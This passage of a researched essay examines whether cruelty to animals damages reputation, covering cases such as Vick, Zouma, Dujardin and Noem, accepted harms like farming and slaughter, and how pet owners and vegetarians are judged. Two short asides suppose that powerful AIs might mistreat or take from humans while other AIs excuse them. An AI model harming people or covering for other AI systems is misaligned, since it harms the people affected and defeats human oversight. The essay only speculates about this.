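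Bigwood had competed more often than Dujardin that season and had beaten her both times they met, which is enough to explain why the selectors chose Bigwood. They could also have held the whipping against Dujardin, because their policy lets them consider what a rider contributes to the team environment, according to Horse & Hound's *Britain’s dressage squad shortlist for the 2026 World Championships is in*.

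### Kristi Noem's dog

Kristi Noem, then the Republican governor of South Dakota, revealed in a memoir published in May 2024 that she had shot her 14-month-old dog, Cricket. She wrote that she shot the dog in a gravel pit about 20 years earlier, after it spoiled a pheasant hunt and killed a neighbour's chickens.

Noem was hoping at the time to become Donald Trump's running mate, so it seems strange that she told the story. Reynold Nesiba, a Democratic leader in the state senate, told Fortune (2024) that lawmakers had heard for years that she killed a dog in a "fit of anger", and he thought she wanted to get the story out before somebody else did. If he is right, she expected the shooting to damage her reputation and was trying to limit the damage.

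No court or official body punished Noem, so anything she lost was due to damage to her reputation. In a national poll of 1,794 adults that May, 66 per cent disapproved of the shooting, according to Hot 105's *New Yahoo News/YouGov poll*. Noem replied to critics that city people don't understand rural life, but 58 per cent of voters in her largely rural state also thought the killing was unjustified. Their answers depended heavily on party. FOX 13's *Parties split on whether Gov. Kristi Noem was justified in shooting dog* reports that almost 6 in 10 Republicans thought it was justified, compared with 1 in 10 Democrats. Some Republicans may have been used to farmers shooting troublesome dogs, but others were probably making excuses for a politician they liked.

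It is less clear how much the story lowered her overall standing. In the same poll of 500 South Dakota voters, 39 per cent viewed her favourably, 13 points fewer than in October 2020, according to South Dakota News Watch, but other events in those three and a half years may have contributed to the drop. Talking Points Memo's *Cricket’s Poll Numbers Surge in South Dakota* offers a better comparison, with approval of her work as governor falling from 59 per cent in an April poll to 52 per cent in May. If the April poll was about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 30. However, the memoir also caused a scandal over her claim to have met the leader of North Korea, and the polls can't separate the effects of the two stories.

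The shooting may have kept Noem from becoming the vice-presidential nominee. In the South Dakota poll, 55 per cent of Republicans said Trump should not choose her. But Trump had several other candidates and might have preferred one of them anyway. He called her "terrific" after the story came out, and about six months later, in November, he picked her to run the Department of Homeland Security.

Trump fired her on 5 March 2026, according to TMZ's *Trump Fires DHS Secretary Kristi Noem, Names Markwayne Mullin as Replacement* (2026). The dog is unlikely to have been the reason, since he knew about it when he appointed her. She then served as his envoy to a group of countries in the Americas but had left that post by mid-October, according to CBS News' *Kristi Noem no longer serving as Trump envoy*.

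People still remember that Noem killed her dog Cricket. When she posted a photo of herself with a new hunting dog that month, social media users urged her not to kill this one too. Political Wire's *Kristi Noem Poses with New Hunting Dog* (2026) mentions the ridicule alongside a report that she was moving to her third job in the administration. The photo drew thousands of comments and made the news in Denmark. Martinsen's *Tidligere Trump-minister har fået ny hund* (2026) covered the reaction, and its headline was a plea to her not to shoot the dog.

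### Why people took them back

| Person | Video | Apology | First major return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vick | None made public | Yes, though the judge had doubts | New team after two years, mostly spent in prison |
| Zouma | Yes | Yes | Never stopped playing |
| Dujardin | Yes | Yes | Competed again after a year |
| Noem | None | No, she defended the killing | Cabinet nomination after about six months |

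The Zouma and Dujardin cases would probably never have become public without video, but video doesn't explain who lost most. Vick lost more than either of them, and there was no video of him.

An apology does not seem necessary, since Noem defended what she did and still joined the cabinet, but it may help with tribunals. Heath Ryan, an Australian Olympic rider, was filmed repeatedly hitting a horse. He denied abusing it and said he was trying to save a dangerous animal from euthanasia. The FEI's tribunal suspended him for 18 months, six months longer than Dujardin, but fined him only 3,000 Swiss francs, as Jones (2026) reported in *Suspended Olympic rider maintains whip use was ‘last-chance rescue’*. The two incidents differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak.

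A player's usefulness to his club explains more. Suppose that keeping a player who mistreated a cat costs a club £1 million in lost sponsorship and goodwill. The club should drop him if he is worth £100,000 more than his replacement but keep him if he is worth £5 million more, though fans may think equally badly of him in either case. This would explain why the Zouma brothers fared so differently, although their clubs may also have differed in how much they cared about cats.

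It would also explain why sponsors tended to leave while employers stayed. Adidas paid Zouma for his image, which the video had ruined, while West Ham paid him to defend, which he could still do as well as before. Brooke, a horse charity, had even less reason to wait, since it could hardly use an ambassador known for whipping a horse. Nike dropped Vick when his name put customers off and signed him again once he was winning again.

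A kinder explanation, that people believed the offenders had changed, could apply to Vick but not to Zouma or Noem. Vick served his sentence and then spoke against dogfighting for the Humane Society, an American animal charity, so the Eagles had some reason to think he would not do it again. West Ham kept picking Zouma before anyone could know whether he had changed, and Noem did not say that she had done anything wrong.

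An employer may also conclude from how a man treats animals that he is cruel, but see no reason to act on it because it seems irrelevant to the job. A player who kicks a cat, for example, may still be good at his sport.

These cases support the third premise, that observers act on what they infer in ways that harm the person they judge. But the cases also suggest that the harm is smallest for people whom others badly need. This gives us less reason to hope that reputation would restrain powerful AIs, since an AI that mistreated humans might have a lot to offer the AIs judging it.

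### What famous cases leave out

These four cases are famous because they caused outrage, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. If a thousand people beat their dogs and their neighbours find out, but only one case becomes a national scandal, we can learn little from that case about what happened to the other 999 people, most of whom may have lost nothing.

Two of the cases are weak evidence for this, because the large losses came only after the story reached the public. If Nesiba is right, politicians in South Dakota knew about Noem's dog for years, and voters elected her governor twice in that time. Somebody watched and filmed Dujardin whipping the horse, yet her career continued undisturbed for several years.

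Famous people's cases can also understate the lasting harm of exposure. A cleaner who loses her job over a video of her hitting a dog has no rare talent to persuade an employer to take her back. If she never finds another job, newspapers are unlikely to report it.

A fair test would start with everyone exposed in some period, including people whose cases attracted no attention. For example, researchers could take everyone convicted of animal cruelty in one region over five years and match them with people of similar age, work and criminal history who received similar sentences for shoplifting. They could then check who still had a job and a home two years later. If the animal abusers had lost more, that would suggest that people penalize cruelty itself and not just a conviction. Studies of sponsors or voters would need similar comparisons, with measurements from before the exposure. No such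 study of sponsorship, hiring or votes is well known.

### Public registers of abusers

Some American governments have tried to make it easier to find out whether an ordinary person has abused animals. Suffolk County in New York created a register of convicted animal abusers in 2010, and Tennessee followed with the first statewide one in 2016. Tennessee publishes offenders' names and photographs online for two years after a first conviction and five years after a later one. Florida passed a law in 2025 requiring the state to publish its own list.

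Registers have two main purposes. The first is to stop abusers from getting more animals, by letting shelters and breeders check buyers' names. Some local laws require sellers to check, which makes the penalty a legal one. The second purpose, the only one that relies on reputation, is to warn neighbours, employers and partners, who can then decide whether to avoid the person.

There does not seem to be good evidence that registers achieve either purpose. They can list only people convicted in court, often only of the most serious offences, and most cruelty never leads to a conviction. They also help only people who think to check them. The ASPCA, a large American animal charity, has argued that registers reach too few people to be a good use of resources. A good test would check whether people on a register are less likely to acquire another animal, or to reoffend, than people convicted of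 the same offence just before it opened. Comparing cruelty rates before and after a register opened would not show whether it worked, because the publicity might also lead people to report more cruelty.

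## Why farming, slaughter and other accepted harms cost little reputation

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles United Nations figures. That is almost 11 for every person alive. The total rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. It excludes fish, which the UN counts by weight. It also excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. In the United States, federally inspected plants slaughtered 9.69 billion chickens in 2025, or about 300 a second, according to USDA's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026).

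Nearly everyone helps to pay for animal farming and slaughter. In a 2018 poll across 28 countries, only 5 per cent of people said they were vegetarian and 3 per cent said they were vegan (Mathieu and Ritchie, 2022, *What share of people say they are vegetarian, vegan, or flexitarian?*). Polls that ask people to describe their own diet tend to overstate how many abstain from meat. Faunalytics' *The Aspirational Plate*, a 2026 review of 837 nationally representative sources from 58 countries, found that 3.24 per cent of North Americans say they are vegetarian, but only 0.75 per cent never eat meat.

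Farming, slaughter and pest control are accepted harms, meaning that custom or law permits them. They far outnumber the harms that ruin reputations. The FBI data that Addington analysed covered more than 8,700 cruelty offences, and American slaughterhouses kill that many chickens in about half a minute. The police never hear about most cruelty, but even if Americans secretly tormented 10 million animals a year, each would have to suffer almost a thousand times as much as a slaughtered chicken for the total suffering of the two groups to match.

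The fourth premise of the argument from animals to AI is therefore false for most harm to animals, because the damage to reputation is too small or too narrow to change what people do.

Companies are a partial exception. Over the past decade or so, campaigners have persuaded many large food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, often by threatening them with bad publicity. The share of American hens living outside cages has risen from under a tenth to more than a third. Some of the rise is due to state laws rather than reputation, and the hens still go to slaughter. But the campaigns' results suggest that organized pressure can make an accepted harm a risk to a company's reputation, even though hardly anyone thinks worse of the company's customers.

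There are four plausible reasons why accepted harm to animals does so little damage to a person's reputation: almost everyone takes part in it, it serves a purpose, it happens out of sight, and the people who would have to condemn it have a motive not to.

### Almost everyone does it

An observer can learn little about someone from an act that almost everyone commits. Suppose that 5 per cent of people are callous and that, as in North America, 99.25 per cent eat meat. The probability that a given meat-eater is callous is highest if every callous person eats meat, and even then it is only 0.05 divided by 0.9925, or 5.04 per cent.

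The limit is higher where more people abstain from meat. Faunalytics' *Veganism Around The World* summarizes surveys in which meat-eaters were the majority in every country except India, where about 30 per cent of people were vegetarian and 9 per cent vegan. The samples were small, so these figures are rough. If 40 per cent of Indians abstain, the probability that a meat-eater there is callous could be as high as 8.3 per cent.

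People in India are sometimes penalized for eating meat. Some housing societies in Mumbai, for example, refuse tenants who eat it. But diet in India is closely tied to religion and caste, and these refusals often serve to keep out Muslims, so they are poor evidence that people see meat-eaters as callous.

This explanation is consistent with the finding that perceived rarity did not explain why people thought so badly of the man who beat his girlfriend's cat. Both acts in that study were uncommon, so it could not show what happens when nearly everyone does something. An act has to be fairly uncommon to reveal much about a person's character, though many uncommon acts reveal nothing about it.

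How common a harm is does not explain why farmers keep their good reputations either. Very few people in rich countries keep 30,000 chickens in a shed, so an observer could in principle learn something about a man who does, but his neighbours rarely seem to hold it against him.

### The harm serves a purpose

A farmer wants meat, milk or eggs, and the animal's suffering is a by-product. Observers may care more about this than about the kind of animal. In the Spanish study *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, 624 people imagined seeing someone hit and kick an animal that whimpered and tried to get away. Depending on the participant, the animal was a pet, a member of a protected species or a farm animal. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated how wrong the abuse was at 9.71 on average.

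That average combines all three groups, but even if everyone who read about a pet or a protected animal answered 10, the 207 people who read about the abuse of a farm animal must have averaged at least 9.1. Yet 91 per cent of the participants were omnivores. Apparently the same people can strongly condemn a stranger for kicking a pig and still eat pork, so the small effect of farming on reputation cannot be explained simply by people not caring what happens to pigs.

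Students recruited the participants from among their friends and relatives, and condemning an imaginary stranger requires no sacrifice. The researchers also interpret their results differently, concluding that someone needs a very positive attitude to animals to find the abuse of farm animals unacceptable. Their evidence is that fondness for animals in general predicted people's personal standards more strongly for farm animals (a coefficient of 0.41) than for protected species (0.20). But the coefficient for pets was almost as high, at 0.38, and their conclusion is hard to reconcile with an average of at least 9.1.

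Other experiments suggest that people excuse harm done for a good purpose much more readily when the victims are animals than when they are human. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. The title adapts Nozick's slogan for the view that it is permissible to sacrifice some animals, but not people, for a greater total benefit. Nozick also doubted that cruelty to animals would lead to cruelty to people.

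In one of the studies, 918 people considered a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating for sacrificing 10 to save 100 of the same species was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, add that 65 per cent of participants said it could never be right to kill 10 humans, however many it saved, while only a minority said this about animals.

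People still had some reservations about sacrificing animals, since even the average rating for pigs was much closer to "neither right nor wrong" than to "absolutely right". Saving 100 pigs from a virus is also a far better reason to kill 10 than wanting to eat them.

The way an animal is harmed also matters. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* found that people judge torturing an animal to be worse than killing it painlessly, even when both acts are for fun. In one of its experiments, students thought torture was worse for cows, sheep and chickens as well as for dogs. Anyone who believes that slaughter is quick and painless may therefore see it as a fairly minor wrong, or not wrong at all. That belief does not excuse months of confinement on a crowded farm, which involves suffering as well as death.

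The law also makes exceptions for accepted uses of animals. According to *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, Spain's criminal code punishes cruelty only outside "legally regulated activities", and its 2023 animal welfare law excludes livestock, bullfighting, research animals and hunting dogs. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a practice can become lawful if enough farmers adopt it. The federal humane slaughter law does not cover chickens, by far the most numerous animals in American slaughterhouses.

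But observers excuse only some purposes, so purpose cannot be the whole explanation. Michael Vick's dogfighting ring was meant to make money and entertain people, and that did not excuse it. Many British people who eat lamb would be appalled by a neighbour who fattened and ate spaniels, although his purpose would be the same as theirs. Whether a purpose excuses harm seems to depend partly on whether people already accept that kind of harm.

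### The harm happens out of sight

Most people who eat meat never see an animal slaughtered for it. *Is It a Jungle Out There?* describes how American meatpacking moved from mainly urban to mainly rural areas over about 45 years. Chicago office workers could smell the stockyards in 1900, but their descendants may never have been within 50 miles of a slaughterhouse.

Several American states, with the farming industry's support, have passed laws against undercover filming on farms, though courts have struck some of them down. The industry's support for these laws suggests it expects the public to think worse of farming businesses after seeing what such films show.

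Distance also weakens the connection between a customer and any particular death. American plants slaughter about 28 chickens a year for every American, but no customer causes a particular chicken's death as directly as a man who strangles a cat. The chicken is already dead when the customer reaches the shop, and she can correctly tell herself that leaving it on the shelf would not help it. But shops order fewer chickens if people buy fewer, so a lifetime of purchases probably does affect how many die.

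People can evidently accept a good deal of killing in plain view, which is a reason not to give distance too much weight. For centuries, European villagers killed their own pigs at home, often with neighbours and children helping, and nobody lost standing for it. Distance may matter more now that many people keep pets and think of animals as having personalities, because more people would be upset to see an animal killed.

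### The observers take part too

A woman who decides that eating factory-farmed chicken shows bad character will have to think badly of herself, her parents and nearly everyone she likes. This gives her a motive to find some reason to believe that eating it doesn't show bad character.

One way to do this is to believe that the animals have less of a mind. Bastian and colleagues reported in 2012 that people deny mental capacities to animals bound for slaughter. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two of their studies with 959 American meat-eaters. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb, and read that one would move to another paddock to graze while the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. They then rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, such as pain, fear, joy and planning.

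Participants rated the animal going to slaughter as having less of a mind. The effect was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original study of 66 students. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 62 per cent of participants would have rated that animal lower. The effect seems to be real, but it is much too small to explain by itself why nearly everyone accepts slaughter.

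The replication also leaves the motive uncertain because it excluded vegetarians, so it cannot show whether people with no meat-eating to excuse make the same adjustment. Bastian's team came closer to testing the motive in a third experiment, in which people rated animals when they expected to eat meat soon, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

Across 32 species, the more of a mind participants thought an animal had, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.45) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.83). People may eat certain animals because they think those animals have less of a mind, or they may come to think this because they eat them.

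Children eat meat too, but have had less time to learn how to defend it. In *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) asked 289 people in Britain whether it was okay to eat animals, and why. Children aged 9 to 11 were more likely than adolescents and adults to be opposed or unsure. They were also less likely to argue that eating meat is natural or that slaughter can be humane.

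So eating meat does not automatically make people approve of it, and adults' acceptance seems to be partly learned. But children seldom choose what they eat, so they may feel less need to justify it. Across all ages, only 54 per cent of participants clearly thought that eating animals was okay, while 31 per cent were undecided and 16 per cent were opposed. About a third gave conflicting arguments, such as that people need meat to be healthy but that animals do not deserve to die for it, which leaves them poorly placed to condemn others for eating meat.

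Shunning meat-eaters is also impractical, regardless of motives. An observer in North America who shunned them would have fewer than 1 in 100 people left to deal with. She would lose almost every possible friend, employer and husband, while each of them would lose only her. A strict vegetarian therefore has good reason to keep her objections to herself, especially since people sometimes react badly to vegetarians who voice them.

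Observers' own participation in these harms therefore seems to be the most important of the four explanations. It makes condemning others uncomfortable and shunning them nearly impossible. It also helps explain why observers tend to excuse harms that serve their own purposes. If most powerful AIs came to benefit from taking things from humans, each would have the same reasons not to hold it against the others.

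### Butchers, juries and crime

Slaughter workers kill far more animals than any sadist, so they should be a good test of whether killing animals makes people cruel. Kant and Locke both thought the English kept butchers off juries because their work made them cruel, and Kant thought the same of doctors.

England does not seem to have had a law excluding butchers from juries. Whether a man could be a juror depended mainly on how much property he had, and eighteenth-century lawyers listed the exclusion of butchers among popular mistakes about the law. A statute from the reign of Henry VIII did excuse surgeons from juries, but as a privilege. Two philosophers readily believed the story about butchers, which is some evidence that butchers had a reputation for cruelty, though not that they were cruel.

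The modern evidence comes mostly from crime statistics. *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates* (Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz, 2009) studied 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. Counties with more slaughterhouse workers had more arrests, including for violent crimes, rape and other sex offences. The paper did not find the same pattern in other industries with similarly hard and dangerous manual work, and concluded that the killing itself might be responsible.

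This comparison is helpful, but the data cannot show who committed the crimes. A new slaughterhouse may bring hundreds of young men to a small town, raise rents and leave the police short of staff. The extra people arrested could be workers, their neighbours or people who came to sell them drugs. Arrests may also rise because some officers watch a town full of newcomers more closely.

Other studies have had mixed results. Artz, Orazem and Otto found no evidence that growth in meatpacking affected growth in crime in rural counties of 12 Midwestern states between 1990 and 2000. They compared changes in crime where the industry had grown with changes elsewhere, and matched counties that were about equally likely to attract a plant, in case companies chose places where crime was already rising. But *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities* found that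 counties with a slaughterhouse had more arrests overall, including more for rape and offences against the family.

*Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) may have the best design so far. It uses a 2007 hygiene reform in Colombia that led more than 400 slaughterhouses to close. The plants closed at different times, and for reasons that presumably had little to do with crime. Assault and theft fell in municipalities that lost all their slaughterhouses.

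The hardening claim predicts the fall in assaults but not the fall in theft. Cattle thieves may have lost a convenient place to sell stolen animals, or the closures may have changed who lived in the town or spent time there.

Studies suggest that slaughterhouse work is bad for the workers. In a systematic review of 14 studies, Slade and Alleyne found that slaughterhouse workers had poorer mental health than other people. They also found some evidence linking the work to antisocial behaviour in general and to sexual offences in particular, but not to violent crime. Injury, low pay and repetitive work could account for much of the distress, and people with few other options may have been struggling before they took the job.

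There is some evidence that slaughterhouses raise crime nearby, but it is inconsistent and gives an observer little reason to fear any particular slaughterhouse worker.

### Inherited stigma

People have sometimes penalized slaughter workers severely anyway. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), many people who slaughtered animals or tanned hides belonged to hereditary outcast groups. The government abolished outcast status in 1871, but the outcasts' descendants, now called burakumin, continued to face discrimination in marriage and employment. In 1975 it emerged that companies had been buying secret directories of burakumin districts to check job applicants' addresses.

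This is real damage to reputation, and the companies even paid for the information, but it had little to do with cruelty. In Buddhist and Shinto belief, contact with death was polluting, and people thought families passed the pollution on. An applicant whom a company turned down in 1975 might never have hurt an animal. Samurai had worn armour containing leather from the outcasts' workshops without losing rank.

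Such a stigma doesn't seem to help animals much either. As long as people want leather and meat, it mostly determines who does the killing. The job goes to people who have little standing to lose or cannot find better work. *Is It a Jungle Out There?* notes that meatpacking in the United States has long relied on immigrants.

### Why the customer escapes blame

It is odd to blame the man who kills the pig but not the people who pay him to, because in other cases paying someone to do harm is no excuse. If a woman hires a man to murder her husband, most people would consider her at least as bad as the killer.

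Disgust may explain some of the difference. The slaughterman gets blood on his clothes and handles dead bodies, while his customer buys meat wrapped in plastic. Observers may also imagine how they would feel doing his job and conclude that he must not feel the same way. But he may have felt just as they would at first and got used to the work because he needed the wages. The customer usually has more choice, since she could buy beans instead of meat.

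A simpler reason is that most of the people judging are customers, who far outnumber slaughtermen and lose nothing by blaming them. Vick's case supports this explanation. He paid for most of a dogfighting operation, and people blamed him for all of it, not just for the dogs he helped to kill. Most of them had never paid for a dogfight. If half the country had regularly gone to dogfights, people might have blamed him much less.

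### How bull-baiting became disreputable

Accepted harms sometimes lose their acceptance. English crowds had been watching dogs attack tethered bulls for centuries when Parliament considered a bill to ban the sport in 1800. The bill failed by two votes, and another failed in 1802. The politician William Windham, the best-known opponent of both bills, thought it unfair to take away the amusements of the poor while gentlemen kept hunting and shooting.

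By 1835 opinion had shifted enough for Parliament to ban bull-baiting, bear-baiting and cockfighting. The Quaker MP Joseph Pease introduced the law, and evangelical Christians and the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, founded in 1824, had campaigned for it. Magistrates and employers helped them, though many of these cared more about drunken crowds and lost days of work than about the bulls.

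Public disapproval alone did not always stop the sport. The people of Stamford, Lincolnshire, kept chasing a bull through the town every November for several years after the ban. They stopped only after the authorities repeatedly sent in soldiers and police from London, at considerable cost to the town.

Windham had a point that it was inconsistent to ban bull-baiting but not fox-hunting. Most of the people who ended bull-baiting had never enjoyed it, so they gave up nothing by condemning it. Many members of Parliament did enjoy fox-hunting, and it remained legal in England until 2005.

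South Korea's ban on the dog meat trade followed a similar course. Foreign criticism before the 1988 Seoul Olympics embarrassed the government, which pushed dog meat restaurants out of sight, but people went on eating there. Opinion changed more as dogs became common pets and local activists publicized conditions on the farms. In Gallup polls, the share of South Koreans who had eaten dog in the past year fell from 27 per cent in 2015 to 8 per cent in 2022. In January 2024 the National Assembly voted 208 to 0 to ban breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for food, with penalties from 2027, but did not restrict the pork trade. By then only a small minority of voters ate dog, so a politician could condemn the trade without criticizing what most voters ate.

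## Whether kindness to animals improves a person's reputation

Kindness to animals sometimes improves a person's reputation, but how much depends heavily on the form the kindness takes. Women seem to find men with dogs more attractive. Meat-eaters tend to think vegetarians are slightly more moral than other people, but many dislike them anyway.

An observer learns different things about a person from affection for their own pet, costly help to an unfamiliar animal, and refusal to take part in harm that most people accept. A man who adores his spaniel shows that he can be affectionate, but the spaniel returns his affection. If he pays a vet £2,000 to save a stray he found by the road, he gets much less back, so it is easier to believe he did it for the dog. A woman who refuses to eat meat accepts some inconvenience for animals she will never meet, but her refusal may also sound like criticism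 of everyone else at the table.

### Affection for a pet

Owning a pet can't reveal much about someone's character, because so many people do it. Herzog (2014) reports in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping* that about two-thirds of households in the United States and half in Britain have a pet. Suppose that 5 per cent of people are callous, and that half of them own pets, compared with two-thirds of everyone else. Learning that someone owns a pet should then lower the probability that they are callous only from 5 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

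People nevertheless treat a person with a dog better. *Domestic Dogs as Facilitators in Social Interaction* (Guéguen and Ciccotti, 2008) describes four field experiments. In three of them, someone asked strangers for money or dropped coins, and strangers helped more often if the person had a dog. In the fourth, a handsome man approached 240 women he did not know, suggested a drink later and asked for their phone numbers. *Not the Cat's Meow?* (Kogan and Volsche, 2020) reports that 28.3 per cent of the women agreed when he had a dog, and 9.2 per cent when he was alone.

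This is a large effect on people's behavior. But the man knew when he had a dog with him, and may have been more relaxed and charming as a result. Other researchers have also questioned the data in several of Guéguen's field experiments, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

It is also unclear whether the women inferred anything about the man's character or just liked the dog. Wells (2004), in *The facilitation of social interactions by domestic dogs*, recorded how 1,800 pedestrians reacted to a woman who was alone or with a Labrador puppy, an adult Labrador, a Rottweiler, a teddy bear or a potted plant. More people ignored her when she had the Rottweiler than when she had either Labrador. Looking after a Rottweiler presumably takes as much kindness as looking after a Labrador, so the pedestrians were reacting at least partly to the dog.

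Written descriptions avoid this problem, since there is no dog to pat. In an Israeli experiment, *Dog ownership increases attractiveness* (Tifferet, Kruger and colleagues, 2013), women read about either a "cad", who put his effort into seducing women, or a "dad", who was kind and nurturing. Some of the descriptions mentioned that the man owned a dog. The dog made both men more attractive as long-term partners, and it helped the cad more. We would expect this if women took the dog as evidence that a man could commit to looking after someone, since the dad's description already gave them plenty of that evidence. But the other descriptions didn't mention any pet, so a different domestic detail, such as a vegetable garden, might have worked just as well.

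Many single pet owners say they would judge a date by how he or she reacted to their pet. In 2014 the dating site Match.com and the pet retailer PetSmart surveyed about 2,300 single American pet owners, of whom 1,210 replied. Langley (2016), in *How Your Pet Can Influence Your Love Life*, reports that 553 women and 277 men, about three-quarters of the women and three-fifths of the men, said they would do this. According to UNLV's *It's Raining Dogs, Hallelujah, Cats Not So Much*, 536 of 727 women said they would not date someone who disliked pets.

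These figures probably overstate how much pets matter to reputation. Everyone in the survey owned a pet, and a woman who owns a dog has a practical reason to avoid men who dislike dogs, whatever she thinks of their character.

Gray, Volsche and colleagues (2015), in *The Roles of Pet Dogs and Cats in Human Courtship and Dating*, also found from the same survey that dogs mattered more than cats on nine of 11 measures. Kogan and Volsche then tested the effect of a cat in an experiment. They photographed two men, each once alone and once with a cat on his lap. They showed both pictures of one man to 708 women aged 18 to 24 and both pictures of the other to 680.

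The cat did not help either man. Of the 690 women who considered the first man for a long-term relationship, 214 were less willing to date him when he was pictured with the cat, 125 were more willing, and the cat made no difference to the rest. For the second man, 142 were less willing and 130 more willing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women who described themselves as cat people tended to prefer the pictures with the cat.

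Yet the cat did make the men seem kinder. The women rated each man on six traits, such as warm, gentle and sympathetic, for a total between 6 and 42. With the cat, the median total rose from 31 to 34 for the first man and from 30 to 32 for the second. But the women also thought the men less masculine with the cat, which may have outweighed the benefit of seeming kinder. People do not always treat someone better when they think better of his character.

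### Whether care for animals evolved as a signal

Some researchers think that people evolved to care for animals partly because it showed others that they would make good parents. People choosing a partner want to know whether that partner will look after children, but they can't observe this until they have some. Looking after a helpless animal takes similar patience and is harder to keep up without it, so it would be an honest signal, meaning one that is difficult to fake. If people who cared for animals attracted better partners and had more surviving children, the tendency would spread.

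Bradshaw and Paul (2010), in *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation*, suggest that adolescent girls in prehistory might have shown how good they would be as mothers by caring for young animals. Modern men also behave as if pets signal something to potential partners. PsyPost's *Men seeking long-term mates are more likely to display photos of children* (2022) describes a study by Zinck and colleagues in which men looking for a long-term partner were more likely to show children or pets (mostly dogs) in their dating profiles than men looking for a short-term one.

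Herzog doubts that people evolved to keep pets for this or any other purpose. When he wrote, nobody had tested whether people who love animals have more children. Pet-keeping also varies too much between societies to look like a human instinct. He cites Gray and Young's review of 60 societies. People lived with dogs in 53 of them but treated the dogs as pets in only 22, regularly beat them in 13, and played with them in three. Even in Britain and the United States, ordinary people have kept pets for only about 200 years.

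People often seem to choose pets according to fashion. After Disney re-released *101 Dalmatians* in 1985, yearly registrations of Dalmatian puppies in America rose from 8,170 to 42,816 within eight years. Herzog and his colleagues also found that well-behaved breeds were no more popular than badly behaved ones.

Some other evolutionary explanations don't involve signalling. The psychologist John Archer thinks that pets exploit people's parental instincts, much as a cowbird chick exploits the birds whose nest it hatches in. In The Conversation's *The science behind why some people love animals*, Bradshaw suggests that groups that included animal lovers would have ended up with better livestock, because early herders who kept some animals as pets would have stopped them from breeding with wild ones and been reluctant to eat them in a famine.

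The evidence for the signalling hypothesis is therefore weak. Modern observers can still learn something about a man from how he treats his dog, as long as they have noticed that people who are patient with dogs tend to be patient with children.

### Costly help to a strange animal

Helping an unfamiliar animal should be stronger evidence of a person's character than owning a pet, because fewer people do it and they get less in return. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would pay a large vet's bill for a stray, but only 1 per cent of callous people would. An observer who learns that a man has paid such a bill should lower the probability that he is callous from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

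The Match.com survey offers a little evidence that people reward kindness to animals. According to Langley, women found men with adopted pets the most attractive. But adopting a dog from a shelter often costs less than buying one from a breeder, and the new owner gets a companion, so the survey is a poor test of how people judge a sacrifice.

Some people evidently believe they can gain from being seen rescuing animals. Social media users have put puppies and kittens in danger to film themselves saving them, and this was common enough for YouTube to ban such videos explicitly in 2021. These people wanted views and donations, so viewers must have been rewarding apparent rescuers. Fake rescues also make real ones less informative about the rescuer, because viewers can't be sure that a man pulling a kitten from a drain didn't put it there.

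In a good experiment, participants would read about a man who spends £2,000 on surgery for either a stray dog, his own dog or a stranger's child, then decide how much of their own money to entrust to him. If they trusted him more for helping the stray than for helping his own dog, that would suggest they reward the sacrifice and not just fondness for dogs.

### Vegetarians and vegans

People who refuse to take part in socially accepted harm to animals probably spare more animals than most pet owners help, but others often think less of them for it. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) tested whether meat-eaters disparage vegetarians because they expect vegetarians to look down on them.

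In their first study, 47 students who ate meat rated the morality of various groups from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral). On average, they gave themselves 1.60 and rated vegetarians slightly higher than non-vegetarians (0.53 versus 0.21). But they expected vegetarians to see a gap about nine times as large, rating vegetarians 2.02 and non-vegetarians −0.87.

The students also wrote three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians. Nearly half (47 per cent) wrote at least one negative word, usually about personality, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more morally superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative that student's words were (a correlation of −0.52). The students were not asked for words about meat-eaters, so we can't tell how unusual this negativity was.

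The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since students who already disliked vegetarians may have assumed the worst about them. The second study dealt with this by varying the order of the questions. Of 255 students who ate meat, some estimated how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, while others gave their ratings first. Thinking about being judged made the ratings more negative by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but the students had learned nothing new about vegetarians, so it supports the idea that people disparage vegetarians partly in self-defence.

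Later work has distinguished between seeming moral and being likeable. PsyPost's *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans* (2021) describes an experiment in which De Groeve and colleagues randomly assigned 412 British meat-eaters to answer questions about people with different diets. Participants found vegetarians and vegans less socially attractive, partly because they seemed moralistic.

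A vegan's reasons also affect how people judge them. *Moralistic stereotyping of vegans* reports two experiments. In the first, 390 people read about a vegan campaigner. They thought her more moral, but no more arrogant, if she campaigned for animals rather than for health. In the second, 1,177 people judged vegans who cared about animals to be more committed to morality, and more arrogant about it, than vegans who cared about their health. Participants generally found vegans less socially attractive if they cared about animals rather than their health, or if they campaigned.

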